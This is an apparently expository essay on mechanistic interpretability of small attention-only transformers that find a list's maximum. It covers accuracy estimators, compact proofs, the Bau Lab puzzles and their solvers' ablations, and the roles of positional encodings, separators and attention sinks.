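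For the fully trained model, the estimate was 0.99992 and the measured value was 0.99990. This is a weak test, because any estimate based on the assumption that the model works would also be close to 1. Wu therefore made 100 damaged copies by adding random noise to every weight. He estimated the soft accuracy of each copy and compared the estimate with a measurement on 10,000 random lists. The estimates followed the measurements but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Using more than ten groups consistently lowered the estimates.

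The independence assumption may explain part of the excess. If the right answer is 51 and 50 is also in the list, 50 is usually the strongest competitor. It gets more of the remaining attention than any smaller number, and the OV circuit raises its logit. The estimator treats attention weight and OV effect as unrelated, so it does not account for 50 having both a high weight and a strong effect on its own logit. Grouping would weaken 50 further in the estimate, since 50 shares its tenth with four numbers that barely raise the logit of 50. Wu did not test this explanation, but it fits the lower estimates he got with more groups.

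The true accuracy can be lower than the estimate, as it was on average for the damaged models, and the method gives no margin of error. By contrast, measuring accuracy on 10,000 random lists gives a standard error of at most half a percentage point, and the result does not tend to be too high. However, the estimator has few adjustable settings, and Wu did not use its results to tune it, so he is unlikely to have simply fitted it to the answer.

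Wu also left open whether his argument counts as an explanation. The Center proposes testing this with surprise accounting, which adds up the surprise of each fact the argument takes from the model. The total should not exceed a limit based on how many settings training had to choose from. Wu puts this limit at roughly the number of weights, though it should be lower if the model's behaviour does not depend on their exact values. An argument over the limit describes details of the model without explaining why it works. Wu did not do the full calculation but strongly suspected that his estimator was over the limit.

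### Extensions to other networks

Researchers soon applied Gross and colleagues' approach to other small tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compares explanations of networks that combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering four objects. The paper's own explanation yields proofs with tighter bounds and shorter computations than an earlier explanation does. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the MLP, a component that the maximum models lack, as a form of numerical integration, which approximates an integral by a finite sum. Earlier work on modular addition had left the MLP as a black box. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for mechanistic explanations in general, because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

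In all this work, people had to write a new argument for each kind of model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), with Gross as one of its corresponding authors, outlines a way to automate this step. A crosscoder is a second network that learns to describe a model's activity at many layers with one shared set of features. The proof compares the real activity at each layer with the crosscoder's reconstruction. If a layer can stretch differences by at most a factor K, then

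error after the layer ≤ K × error before the layer + new error

With K = 2 and a new error of 1 at each layer, the bound is 1 after the first layer and 15 after the fourth. For full models, the bounds from current crosscoders are too loose to guarantee anything, though the paper reports a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer.

Part of the new error comes from several features acting on the same neuron. The paper adds a training penalty for this overlap and tests it on a small language model that writes children's stories. With the penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 63 percent of the full reconstruction's performance, compared with 10 percent without it. The penalty makes the features easier to reason about one at a time, but errors still accumulate from layer to layer.

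The Alignment Research Center continued to work on estimation, and *Competing with sampling* reports that in 2025 it made outperforming random sampling its main goal. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this research, describes the conjecture behind that goal. This "matching sampling principle" holds that if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure should be able to estimate it at least as well. Wu's maximum estimator did not meet this standard.

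In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of network, MLPs with random weights, and estimated their average output over random inputs. Like Gabriel Wu's estimator, their method passes distributions through the network. It describes them by their means, their covariances and, for greater precision, higher-order terms that measure how far they depart from a bell curve. The method therefore tracks some of the dependence between neurons that an independence assumption would ignore.

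Their best algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, if the number of layers is fixed and the target error is small enough. They proved this for polynomial activation functions. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and the more common ReLU activation, the method beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for rare events, which sampling seldom encounters.

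The theorem limits the average squared error over random choices of weights, so the estimate for any one network could still be far off. It also does not cover trained networks, whose weights are no longer random. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* doubts that anyone has yet established a defensible link between heuristic arguments and proofs like those of Gross and colleagues. The Alignment Research Center has since opened a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random MLPs.

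## Two puzzle models with special tokens: single digits and two-digit numbers

In the earlier maximum models, the query came from the last number in the list. It can instead come from an answer token, a special symbol placed after the list. David Bau's interpretability laboratory at Northeastern University used an answer token in a puzzle it published in April 2026, which included two trained models for readers to analyze.

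Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026) describes both models as attention-only transformers trained to 100 percent accuracy. Puzzle 1a has one attention layer and takes digits from 0 to 9, each with its own token. Puzzle 1b has two attention layers and takes numbers from 0 to 99, each split into a tens token and a ones token, so the model has to combine the two before it can compare numbers. The lab asked for solutions by the end of April, as notebooks explaining the algorithm step by step.

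### The ARENA and Bau Lab puzzles

The idea came from Callum McDougall, who set monthly challenges for ARENA, a training programme in AI safety engineering. *Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp* says the challenges accompany the first chapter of ARENA's course material. For each challenge, McDougall released a small trained model and asked participants to work out how it solved its task. The September model did arithmetic with digits, and one participant earned an honourable mention for explaining how it determines when to carry. *Mech Interp Challenge October Deciphering the Sorted List* introduced a one-layer sorting model, and the November model classified running totals as negative, zero or positive.

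McDougall set only a few challenges before turning to other work. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* (2026) credits them as its inspiration and supplies a starter notebook, trained weights and training code with each puzzle. A second puzzle, on counting distinct symbols, followed in May. The lab then took a summer break and planned to return in September 2026.

At a Bau Lab meeting shortly before the launch, speakers discussed why the puzzle format was worth reviving. Many students write to the lab hoping to do research, and a submitted solution would show how those students work. One speaker also argued that nobody fully understands a real language model, but that it can be possible to fully understand a model this small. Someone asked whether the lab would solve each puzzle before releasing it, and got no definite answer. The claim that the models are 100 percent accurate therefore doesn't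 imply that anyone could already explain how they work.

The accuracy claim for 1a is easy to check because there are only 100,000 lists of five digits. For 1b, the difficulty of checking depends on the length of the list, which the puzzle page does not give. If each list had five numbers below 100, there would be 10 billion possible lists. If a test on 10,000 random lists found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be about 0.03 percent, or 3 million of the 10 billion lists.

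### The tokens in each model

One solver's page, *How to read Head 3's OV matrix after finding max-selective attention*, gives the most detail on 1a's design. The page is unreviewed and reports work in progress. The residual stream has 64 dimensions, and the layer has four heads with 16 dimensions each. The model adds a positional encoding to each token's embedding, as in the earlier models.

The vocabulary has 14 tokens. The first ten are the digits, which serve as both inputs and answers. The other four are special tokens, of which the page names only the answer token. The page's example list is 3, 7, 2, 5, 1, and its planned tests cover five number positions, so a sequence contains five digits followed by the answer token. The role of the other three special tokens is unclear, and some may never appear in a list.

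*Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, a solver's analysis of the May puzzle's counting model, lists two special tokens, one for the start of the sequence and one for the answer. Based on this, Puzzle 1a may well have a start token too. The counting model has no separator tokens, so we can't use it to judge whether Puzzle 1a has them between its digits.

For 1b, Bau Lab specifies only that each number becomes two digits. A separator before each number would mark the next digit as a tens digit, but positional encodings could also identify the tens digits without a separator. The puzzle page also doesn't specify how the model outputs a two-digit answer. The model could output one of 100 answer tokens, or the tens digit followed by the ones digit.

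### Attention from a fixed query

In 1a the answer token is the same symbol every time, and it always follows five digits, so the vector at the answer position is identical for every list before the attention layer. For digit d in place i, the score in one head is

score(d, i) = (E[answer] + P[answer])Q · (E[d] + P[i])K / √16

Each head has 50 scores, one for each of the ten digits in each of the five places. Together with a few fixed scores for the special tokens, these determine where the head attends on all 100,000 lists. Each place needs only one row of scores, whereas in Hofstätter's models each possible last number needed its own.

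The direct path also becomes simpler because it starts from the answer token, so its contribution to each logit is the same for every list. It may favour some answers over others, but it cannot help the model tell lists apart. The same is true of a head that puts all its weight on special tokens, since their scores and values are also fixed.

The OV circuit of each head in 1a has 16 dimensions for ten digits, whereas the head in the models of Gross and colleagues had to copy 64 numbers through 32 dimensions. A single head in 1a could therefore give every digit its own coordinate and copy all of them exactly, as in the hand-built model. 1a has four heads, although one good head would be enough for the task.

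### How the four heads divide their attention

The solver measured attention from the answer position on a stratified sample of 10,000 lists, drawn separately from several groups so that rare kinds of list were not outnumbered too heavily by common ones. A uniform sample of the same size would include only about 24 lists whose largest digit is 2 or lower. The table gives the solver's averages, and the last column is the remainder.

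| Head | Lists where the most-attended number is a maximum | Attention on the maximum | Attention on special tokens | Attention on smaller numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.07% | 17.48% | 82.37% | 0.15% |
| 1 | 3.88% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 61.08% | 43.93% | 55.71% | 0.36% |
| 3 | 100.00% | 98.99% | 0.16% | 0.85% |

Head 3 does what the single head did in the earlier models. On every list in the sample, the number it attended to most was a maximum, and it put almost no attention on anything else. Head 1 attends only to special tokens, so it adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream on every list.

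Heads 0 and 2 give the maximum a substantial share of their attention on some lists and very little on others, so they aren't just weaker versions of head 3. On 39 percent of lists, head 2 gives some smaller number more attention than the maximum. Smaller numbers get only 0.36 percent of its attention on average, so the maximum must also get very little on those lists. Nearly all of head 2's 44 percent average attention to the maximum comes from the remaining lists, where the maximum gets about 70 percent. By the same arithmetic, head 0 gives the maximum about a third of its attention on roughly half the lists and almost none on the others.

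The fixed query helps narrow down which lists these are. Suppose head 2 attended strongly to a 5 when 5 was the largest digit, but hardly at all to an 8 when 8 was the largest. On a list with both digits, the 5 would keep its high score and draw much of the attention away from the 8. If that happened often, smaller numbers would get far more than 0.36 percent. Any digit that head 2 attends to strongly must therefore have a lower score than the digits above it. Most likely, heads 0 and 2 attend to the maximum when it is large and to special tokens when it is small. Plotting each head's 50 scores would settle this and show where the change occurs.

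Another solver's equally informal working notes describe a small test. The solver moved a single 2 through a list of 1s, from 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 to 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, and compared the attention patterns. Only head 3's pattern changed noticeably. This is consistent with heads 0 and 2 attending mostly to special tokens when the largest digit is only 2.

Head 3's output stayed the same while its attention moved, a result described as surprising in the notes. This happens because the output is a weighted average of the values. When the 2 moves to another position, its large weight moves with it, so the average is still mostly the value of a 2. Only the positional encodings could change the output, and their effect on the values must be small.

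None of this shows that head 3 copies the digit it attends to. The first solver has not yet checked this, but proposes to do so using head 3's OV table, which has ten rows for the digits and 14 columns for the possible outputs. The solver also plans to repeat the check with each of the five positional encodings added.

### Cutting off the largest number

The second solver then scaled down the attention from the answer position to the largest number, in one head or two at once.

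| Head with no attention to the maximum | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Head 2 | 64% |
| Head 3 | 70% |
| Heads 2 and 3 | 44% |

Chance accuracy is 10 percent, since there are ten possible answers. According to the notes, 44 percent is well above chance, so head 0 and the residual stream still carry some information about the maximum.

Ten percent is the wrong comparison if the solver drew the lists uniformly, because the ten answers are then far from equally common. The largest of five digits is at most m with probability ((m + 1)/10)⁵. The chance that it is exactly m is therefore

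((m + 1)/10)⁵ − (m/10)⁵

| Largest digit | Share of lists |
|---|---|
| 9 | 41.0% |
| 8 | 26.3% |
| 7 | 16.0% |
| 6 | 9.0% |
| 5 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 2.1% |
| 3 or lower | 1.0% |

A model that always answers 9 is right 41 percent of the time, only 3 points below the result of 44 percent. The standard error would be about 2 points on 500 lists and half a point on 10,000, so the difference may or may not be real. The notes don't include the number of lists or how the solver drew them. If the sample had equal numbers of lists for each maximum, always answering 9 would score 10 percent and the solver's reading would be sound.

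Part of that interpretation is wrong for any sample of lists, because the residual stream at the answer position starts as the same vector for every list, as recorded in the notes. This vector may bias the model towards 9, but it holds no information about which digit is the largest. That information must come through the attention heads. Head 0 is a plausible source, because it still attends to the maximum on about half the lists.

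Breaking the accuracy down by the true maximum would show whether the damaged model still tells lists apart. A model that always answered 9 would be right on every list with a 9 and wrong on all the others, so many correct answers on lists with a maximum of 7 or 8 would rule that out. The results for single heads are easier to interpret, because accuracies of 64 and 70 percent are much higher than any fixed answer could achieve on uniformly drawn lists.

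The notes also show that accuracy returned to 100 percent when head 2 kept 8 percent of its original score for the maximum, or when head 3 kept about 17 percent. Completely removing these heads' attention to the largest number lowered accuracy by 30 points or more, so the model does use it. The quick recovery suggests only that the model normally has much more of this attention than it needs, though the solver took it as evidence against the idea that the answer token works by attending to the largest number in these heads.

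How much more depends on what the solver scaled. If it was the attention weight, after softmax, a recovery at 17 percent is unsurprising, because head 3 would still give the maximum about 17 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for all smaller numbers together. If it was the raw score, before softmax, the percentages mean little. A score of zero has no special meaning, so scaling a score towards zero can have opposite effects on two models that behave identically. Suppose one model gives the numbers 7 and 5 scores of 7 and 5, and another gives them scores of −3 and −5. Both put 88 percent of their attention on the 7. Setting the 7's score to zero lowers its weight to 0.7 percent in the first model and raises it to 99.3 percent in the second.

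### Redundancy between the heads

The second solver also removed whole heads. The notes suggest that the heads form two groups, heads 0 and 1 and heads 2 and 3, and that the model answers correctly as long as one head from each group remains. If so, removing head 2 alone should not lower accuracy, although blocking its attention to the maximum lowered accuracy to 64 percent.

Both results can be true because removing a head takes away its whole contribution, while cutting one connection leaves the head active with a changed output. If the solver let the remaining weights add up to one again, head 2 would shift its attention to special tokens even when the maximum is 9. If the inference above is right, head 2 normally does this when the maximum is small, so its output for a list with a 9 would resemble its output for a list of small digits. This could cause more errors than removing head 2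 entirely.

Head 1 adds the same vector on every list. If heads 2 and 3 fail together but heads 1 and 3 succeed, head 1 supplies a fixed shift in the logits. This shift can decide an answer when the other components favour some digits too much, but it carries no information about the list, and the model could get it just as well from the direct path. Replacing head 1's output with its average would preserve the shift and should leave accuracy unchanged. Setting the output to zero removes the shift and can make the head look more important than it is.

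The notes also break down the model's logit by component. Head 3 contributes about 65 percent, head 1 about 0.8 percent and the direct path about 6 percent, which leaves roughly 28 percent for heads 0 and 2. These shares are a poor measure of redundancy because the answer depends on the lead over the next-highest logit. A component that raised all ten logits equally would have a large share without affecting any answer.

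If heads 2 and 3 were simple backups for each other, removing either connection would do little harm and removing both would do a lot. Removing them one at a time lowers accuracy by 36 and 30 points, and removing both lowers it by 56. The joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, whereas backups would make it larger, but a lower limit on accuracy may have limited the joint loss. If the damaged model answers 9 by default, accuracy on uniform lists can't drop much below 41 percent, so the joint loss can't go much above 59 points.

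Other small models divide the work between heads more clearly. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a one-layer model to identify which of two people receives something in a symbolic version of a sentence. The model solved the task perfectly with only two heads, each with a specialised role.

The counting model of the May puzzle is the closest comparison, since it comes from the same series. In Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), the model receives a sequence of ten symbols and counts the different ones. It has two attention layers, no positional encodings and 9,600 weights. In the solver's analysis, each of the four heads in the second layer handles its own set of symbols. One head handles b, another handles f, and the other two handle four symbols each. When the solver replaced one head at a time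 with its average output, accuracy fell to zero on inputs with that head's symbols and stayed at 100 percent on inputs without them. *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle* describes the result as having no redundancy.

One of these heads attends to the start token by default, which favours a low count. Each of the symbols c, e, i and j weakens this attention by changing the query at the answer position. The match between the query and the start token's key falls from 19.2 with none of the four symbols present to 3.6 with all of them, and the count rises by about one with each added symbol.

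The difference between the two tasks may explain why only one model has overlapping heads. In the counting task, if two heads each added one for the same symbol, the total would be too high, so training has to remove the overlap or split the contribution between them. In the maximum task, two heads that both raise the logit of 7 only increase its lead, which slightly lowers the loss.

Redundant heads can still add variance to a model's output, as they do in the simplified mathematical model of attention that Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová study in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*. In their model, a single position in each sequence holds the relevant information, much as a single number decides the maximum. The poster proposes replacing softmax with other functions to reduce the variance. If the 1a model really is right on every list, any such variance must be too small to change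 an answer.

### Joining the digits in the two-digit model

Both solvers measured 1a, and neither they nor the lab's puzzle page describes the algorithm that 1b learned. Dan Wilhelm lists a write-up of the Max of List puzzle on his website without specifying which model it covers. Hand-built solutions can show what two layers make possible and what to look for in the trained weights.

Given the list 39, 41, 47, a model that picked the largest tens digit and the largest ones digit separately would output 49, which isn't in the list. The 9 comes from 39, which has a smaller tens digit, but a single attention layer can't take that into account because a token's score depends only on the token, its position and the query. The model therefore needs an earlier step that attaches each tens digit to its ones digit.

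Layer one can combine the two digits of each number at the ones position. An attention head uses the positional encodings to attend to the previous position and copies the tens digit into spare coordinates of the residual stream. For 47, the position that started with only the 7 then holds both digits. If the tens digit comes first, the digits have to be combined at the ones position, because a position can't attend to later positions. Attention from the middle of the list therefore affects the answer, which it doesn't in a one-layer model.

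Layer two then works like the hand-built model for single numbers. From the answer position, a head scores each ones position by

score = s · (10a + b)

where a is the tens digit, b the ones digit and s the slope. The tens tokens get a very low score, so the head ignores them. With a slope of 1, the list gives these values:

| Number | Digits at the ones position | Attention score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
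| 39 | 3 and 9 | 39 | 0.0003 |
| 41 | 4 and 1 | 41 | 0.0025 |
| 47 | 4 and 7 | 47 | 0.9972 |

The OV circuit copies the two digits into separate sets of answer coordinates, one for tens and one for ones. If 4 has the largest value in the first set and 7 has the largest in the second, the answer is 47.

The factor of 10 can vary, but it must be more than 9. With a factor of 8, both 39 and 41 would score 33, and 40 would score lower than 39. The scores cover a wide range because neighbouring numbers such as 46 and 47 must differ by enough for softmax to separate them, and the tens digit must count for more than nine times as much as the ones digit. At slope 1, the scores run from 0 to 99, compared with 0 to 9 for single digits.

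A slope that is too shallow causes a new kind of mistake. If the list is 38, 39 and 40 and the slope is 0.4, the 40 gets the most attention, at 0.472, followed by 0.316 for the 39 and 0.212 for the 38. But the tens digit 3 appears twice and gets 0.528 in total, more than the 4. The 0 still gets the most attention among the ones digits, so the model would answer 30, which isn't in the list. This mistake can't happen when the largest number gets more than half of the attention.

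### Choosing the tens digit first

People usually compare two-digit numbers by their tens digits and look at the ones digits only to break a tie. A two-layer transformer can do something similar. In layer one, a head at the answer position attends to the largest tens digit and copies it there. Another head joins the digits of each number, as before. In layer two, the score is

score = B · (match with the chosen tens digit) + s · b

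The match is 1 if a number has the chosen tens digit and 0 otherwise. The bonus B must be more than 9 times the slope, or a 39 could outrank a 40.

For 39, 41 and 47, the chosen tens digit is 4. With a bonus of 10 and a slope of 1, the three scores are 9, 11 and 17. The score for 47 is 6 higher than the score for 41 and 8 higher than the score for 39, the same gaps as when the scores were 39, 41 and 47. The attention weights are therefore identical, and a picture of the head's attention on this list would look the same under both algorithms.

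Adding 52 to the list separates them.

| Number | Score from joined digits | Score with the tens digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 39 | 9 |
| 41 | 41 | 1 |
| 47 | 47 | 7 |
| 52 | 52 | 12 |

Both algorithms still pick 52. The algorithm that chooses a tens digit chooses 5, so none of the other three numbers gets the bonus, and 39 moves ahead of 41 and 47 because of its 9. In the algorithm that joins the digits, the scores of the first three numbers don't change. Someone with the weights of 1b could run this comparison in a few minutes. A second test would be to block layer one's attention from the answer position, which would disable the choice of a tens digit but leave the joined scores intact.

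Choosing the tens digit first can fail because softmax in layer one blends the digits instead of picking one. On the list 39, 41 with a slope of 1, layer one gives the 4 a weight of 0.731 and the 3 a weight of 0.269, and the bonus of 10 is split in the same proportion. The 39 then scores 2.7 + 9 = 11.7 and the 41 scores 7.3 + 1 = 8.3, so the head attends to the wrong number. With a slope of 5 in layer one, the scores become about 9.1 and 10.9, and the head attends to the 41.

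This weakness disappears if the model gives its answer one digit at a time. At the answer position it would need only the largest tens digit, which it can find without joining tens and ones digits. It would then receive that digit, a 4 in this example, as its next input token. The query for the ones digit would come from a 4 rather than a blend of 3 and 4, so layer two could look for the largest ones digit that belongs to a 4. If 1b answers this way, the format favours choosing the tens digit first, but if it picks from 100 answer tokens in one step, joining the digits is simpler. The trained model may also mix the two methods, with different heads handling different ranges of numbers.

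## What positional encodings and separator tokens do

The largest number in a list is the same in any order, so a model could find it without knowing where each number stands. With a fixed answer token, as in Puzzle 1a, a single attention layer without positional encodings would in fact ignore the order completely. The answer token always produces the same query, so a number's attention score depends only on which number it is. Let a(t) be the score of number t, v(t) the vector that the head writes if it attends only to t, and n(t) the number of times t occurs in the list. The head's output is then

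output = Σ n(t) · exp(a(t)) · v(t) / Σ n(t) · exp(a(t))

Both sums run over the possible numbers, and special tokens add the same terms on every list, so the formula depends on how often each number occurs but not on where it occurs. The list 3, 7, 2, 5, 1 gives the same output as the other 119 orderings of those digits, apart from rounding. The logits do not change either, because the outputs of multiple heads add up and the direct path starts from the answer token. This holds for any weights, trained or not. The 100,000 lists of five digits fall into 2,002 groups of reorderings, so one run per group would be enough to check such a model.

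The same property prevents the model from solving some other tasks. *Position Coupling* (2024) includes a proof that a one-layer transformer without positional information cannot fully solve order-sensitive tasks such as addition. For example, 12 + 5 and 21 + 5 contain the same tokens and end with the same one, so the model gives both the same answer, although the correct answers are 17 and 26.

If the last number supplies the query, the argument applies only to the numbers before it. Reordering the first three numbers of 3, 7, 2, 5 still changes nothing, but swapping the 3 and the 5 changes the query. The model then has to learn from examples that the last number should not affect where the head attends.

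### Four parts of an attention score

Each vector that enters the head is the sum of an embedding and a positional encoding, so a score splits into four terms. Write ⟨u, w⟩ for the score that a query made from u gives to a key made from w. For a last number y in place n and an attended number x in place i,

score = ⟨E[y], E[x]⟩ + ⟨P[n], E[x]⟩ + ⟨E[y], P[i]⟩ + ⟨P[n], P[i]⟩

The second term depends on neither the last number nor the position of x. It can therefore serve the same purpose as the constant 1 in the hand-built model, which made scores rise with the attended number for every query. The last position's encoding thus marks the answer position even though the token there is an ordinary list number. The embeddings could supply the constant instead if they all shared a component. But a given number comes last in only one random list in 64, whereas the last position's encoding is part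 of the query on every list, so training adjusts the encoding for this purpose far more often.

The third and fourth terms depend on the attended number's position. When each number is a single token, they can only disturb the choice of the largest. Gross and colleagues found that the entries of their position table averaged 0.31 in size, about a quarter of the slope. That is enough to matter on the hardest lists, such as 42, 41, 41, 41, where the trained slope of 1.24 is only 0.14 above the minimum for exact copying. But only 252 of the 16.8 million lists consist of a number and three copies of the next lower one. If the runner-up is 30, the score for 42 leads by almost 15 and the disturbance has no practical effect. Reducing the disturbance further would therefore improve training performance very little.

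A transformer needs information about position when numbers are split into digits. The lists 39, 41 and 31, 49 contain the same four digits, so without encodings or separators a single layer with a fixed answer token would give them the same answer. Two alternating vectors would be enough to mark each digit as tens or ones, but the encodings also have to link each ones digit to the tens digit just before it. With only two vectors, the 3 of 39 and the 4 of 41 would have the same encoding, so the encodings wouldn't show which of them belongs with the 1 of 41.

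### An unreadable plot and a harmless ablation

Two earlier results seem to conflict on how much position matters. Hofstätter could not interpret the QK plot of his two-number model until he added the positional encodings, but Gross and colleagues deleted the positional part of the QK circuit and their models stayed just as accurate.

The two studies left out different terms. Gross and colleagues subtracted the average positional encoding only from the positions that receive attention. On the query side, they kept the last position's full encoding and grouped it with the token part.

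| Term | Hofstätter's first plot | Hofstätter's second plot | Gross and colleagues' models after the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨E[y], E[x]⟩ | present | present | present |
| ⟨P[n], E[x]⟩ | absent | present | present |
| ⟨E[y], P[i]⟩ | absent | present | average over places only |
| ⟨P[n], P[i]⟩ | absent | present | average over places only |

The averages in the last column add the same amount to every score in a list, so softmax cancels them. The difference between the unreadable plot and the working models is therefore the term ⟨P[n], E[x]⟩. This term probably supplies most of the rise in the scores in the two-number model, but this is an inference, since neither study reports it separately.

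The layout of Hofstätter's plot supports this explanation. Every point in a row has the same last number, and the attended number is always in first place. The third and fourth terms therefore add the same constant to every score in a row, which can make the row brighter or darker but can't make the scores rise along it. Alternatively, the scores may already have risen along the rows of the first plot, with the pattern hidden by large differences in brightness between rows that the encodings happened to cancel. Subtracting each row's average score in the first plot would test this.

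An ablation would test the inference directly by running the two-number model on all 4,096 lists with the last place's encoding set to zero in the query but kept in the keys, the values and the direct path. The head should then lose its consistent preference for the larger number. A second run would restore the query and give both places the same average encoding in the keys. This second run, the counterpart of the ablation by Gross and colleagues, should change very little.

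The boundary between token and position is also partly arbitrary. Adding a vector c to every embedding and subtracting it from every positional encoding leaves every sum E[t] + P[i], and so the model's behaviour, unchanged. But it changes the first term and therefore the token-only plot, so the plot could be readable for one model and unreadable for another that behaves identically. The tables of Gross and colleagues do not have this problem, because c cancels in E + P[n], in E plus the average encoding, and in each encoding's deviation from the average.

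In their models, the query side of the main QK pattern has a value of about 0.1243 whichever number comes last, compared with 0.125 for a perfectly constant column of 64 entries. So the last number produces almost the same query each time, much as a fixed answer token would. We can't tell from this figure alone whether the constant comes from the last position's encoding or from a component that the embeddings share.

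### Separators between numbers

An answer token supplies the constant query directly and marks the end of the list. Separators can mark where two-digit numbers begin and end, but the model could also store the numbers themselves at the separator positions.

Suppose a separator follows each two-digit number. Its embedding is the same every time, so a head in the first layer can use positional encodings to attend from the separator to the two digits before it. If the head gives both digits half of its attention, the average size is 5.5 for 47 and for 74 alike. If the tens digit has a score higher by ln 10, or about 2.30, the weights are 10/11 and 1/11, and the separator receives

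(10 × 4 + 7) / 11 = 47/11 ≈ 4.27

For 74, the separator receives 74/11, or about 6.73. Every number is divided by 11 in this way, so a head in the second layer can compare entire numbers by attending only to the separators. Two more heads in the first layer could copy the tens and ones digits to the separator for the output.

Puzzle 1b could work this way, but Bau Lab does not say whether it has separators. If it does, replacing the first layer's output at the separators with its average over many lists would test this directly. A model that stores numbers there would lose most of its accuracy. If the model instead joins the digits at the ones position, as in the earlier hand-built solution, that loss would come from making the same replacement at the ones digits.

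### Idle heads and attention sinks

Besides marking boundaries, special tokens can give a head somewhere to attend when it has nothing to contribute, since softmax weights always sum to one. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes attention sinks as tokens, often the first in the sequence, that receive far more attention than their meaning justifies. Head 1 of Puzzle 1a attends only to special tokens, which fits this description.

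A head with a strong attention sink can still be active. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) distinguish two mechanisms that look the same in a plot of attention weights. In the first, an adaptive NOP (named after the processor instruction that does nothing), the sink's value vector is close to zero, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In the second, broadcast, the sink's value vector is of ordinary size and the head adds it to the residual stream at many positions.

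They trained small models on a task for each mechanism. In one, a single attention head had to reproduce some random input vectors and output zero for the others, with a fixed direction determining which. When the output had to be zero, the trained heads attended to a token whose value vector had shrunk almost to zero. In the other task, a two-layer model had to add a rotated copy of one selected token to every position, and the sink's value vector had a length of about 5.5, similar to those of the other tokens.

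Fesser and colleagues also prove that a strong sink in an idle head must have a small value. If the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output has a length of at most δ and no value is longer than V, then

length of the sink's value ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

If the sink gets 99 percent of the attention, the output has length at most 0.1, and every value vector has length at most 10, then the sink's value vector has length at most about 0.2.

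The decisive measurement for head 1 is the length of the special tokens' values, which the solver's page, *April 2026 Puzzle 1(a)*, does not include. The head's small share of the answer's logit suggests a small value but does not prove it. Fesser and colleagues also check whether a head adds nearly the same vector at many positions, but this does not help in 1a because only one position affects the answer.

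Heads 0 and 2 seem to attend to the maximum when it is large and to special tokens when it is small. A sink can produce this switch by acting as a threshold. If a digit's score is twice its value and the special token's score is 12, then a single 9 gets about 403 times the special token's weight, a single 6 gets the same weight, and a single 3 gets about 1/403 of it. Below the threshold, the head's output depends mostly on the special token's value vector. If that vector is near zero, the head adds almost nothing when all the digits are small. If it is larger, it could raise the logits of small digits and so act as a default answer.

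Interventions in pretrained vision transformers suggest how to tell these cases apart. When Fesser and colleagues set the value of a NOP-like sink to zero, the model's final description of the image hardly changed. Replacing that value with an ordinary token's, or removing the attention to the sink, was much more disruptive. For broadcast-like sinks, setting the value to zero was disruptive, but using a sink value from another image was far less so. Most of what those heads added was therefore the same for every image. In Puzzle 1a, one could set the special tokens' values in heads 0 and 2 to zero on lists of small digits. If the model gave the same answers with similar margins, the heads would be idle on those lists.

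Blocking attention to a special token would be a less reliable test. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that, in models that process images and text together, attention taken from an image sink moves to a text sink and the answers stay nearly the same. If 1a has both a start token and an answer token, attention could move from one to the other in the same way.

The vision experiments also support the idea that some sinks exist because a head has no other way to switch off. Fesser and colleagues trained a model with gates, which are learned controls that can scale a head's output down to zero. NOP-like sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast-like sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80. In another model, registers, which are extra tokens with no image content, drew most of the sink attention away from the other tokens, and both mechanisms then appeared at the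 registers. Like separators, registers take up a place in the sequence without representing part of the input.

In the May counting puzzle, heads often attend to the start token, which still contributes to their output. According to *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, one head in the second layer attends to the symbol b if it is present and to the start token otherwise. The difference between the two outputs raises the count by one. Only this difference matters, so the start token's value need not be near zero. Another head attends to f, or to g, d or h if f is missing, so a fallback doesn't have to be a special token.

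### What the causal mask reveals about order

Bau Lab's counting model has no positional encodings, but its layers can still get information about order from the causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. In a one-layer model, the mask doesn't affect the answer because the last position can attend to the whole list. In a two-layer model, the second layer's input vectors already depend on how much of the sequence each position could attend to.

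Suppose a head in the first layer spreads its attention evenly, and some coordinate of the value vector is 1 for the start token and 0 for every other token. The first position after the start token then receives 1/2 in that coordinate, the second 1/3 and the tenth 1/11. A later layer can read the position from this number. Without a start token, the list 5, 5, 5 would produce the same vector at all three positions, so the model can't get position from the causal mask without some distinctive token.

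In a list of two-digit numbers, separators could let a model tell tens digits from ones digits without positional encodings. If a separator comes before each number and there is no start token, separators make up exactly one third of the tokens visible from any ones digit. From a tens digit, the share is 1/2 for the first number, 2/5 for the second and 5/14 for the fifth. The share is always larger from the tens digit, but the difference shrinks from 0.167 at the first number to 0.024 at the fifth.

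The counting model uses the mask differently. Each head in its first layer detects one of the symbols a, h, d and g. Every later symbol except b and f attends to the detected symbol, and the head writes a mark at the later symbol's position. In a shortened sequence a, c, h, c, the first c receives the mark for a, and the second c receives the marks for a and h. If the order is h, c, a, c, the first c has only the mark for h, but the last c again has both. Marks therefore accumulate along the sequence, and the last position that is neither b nor f has all of them.

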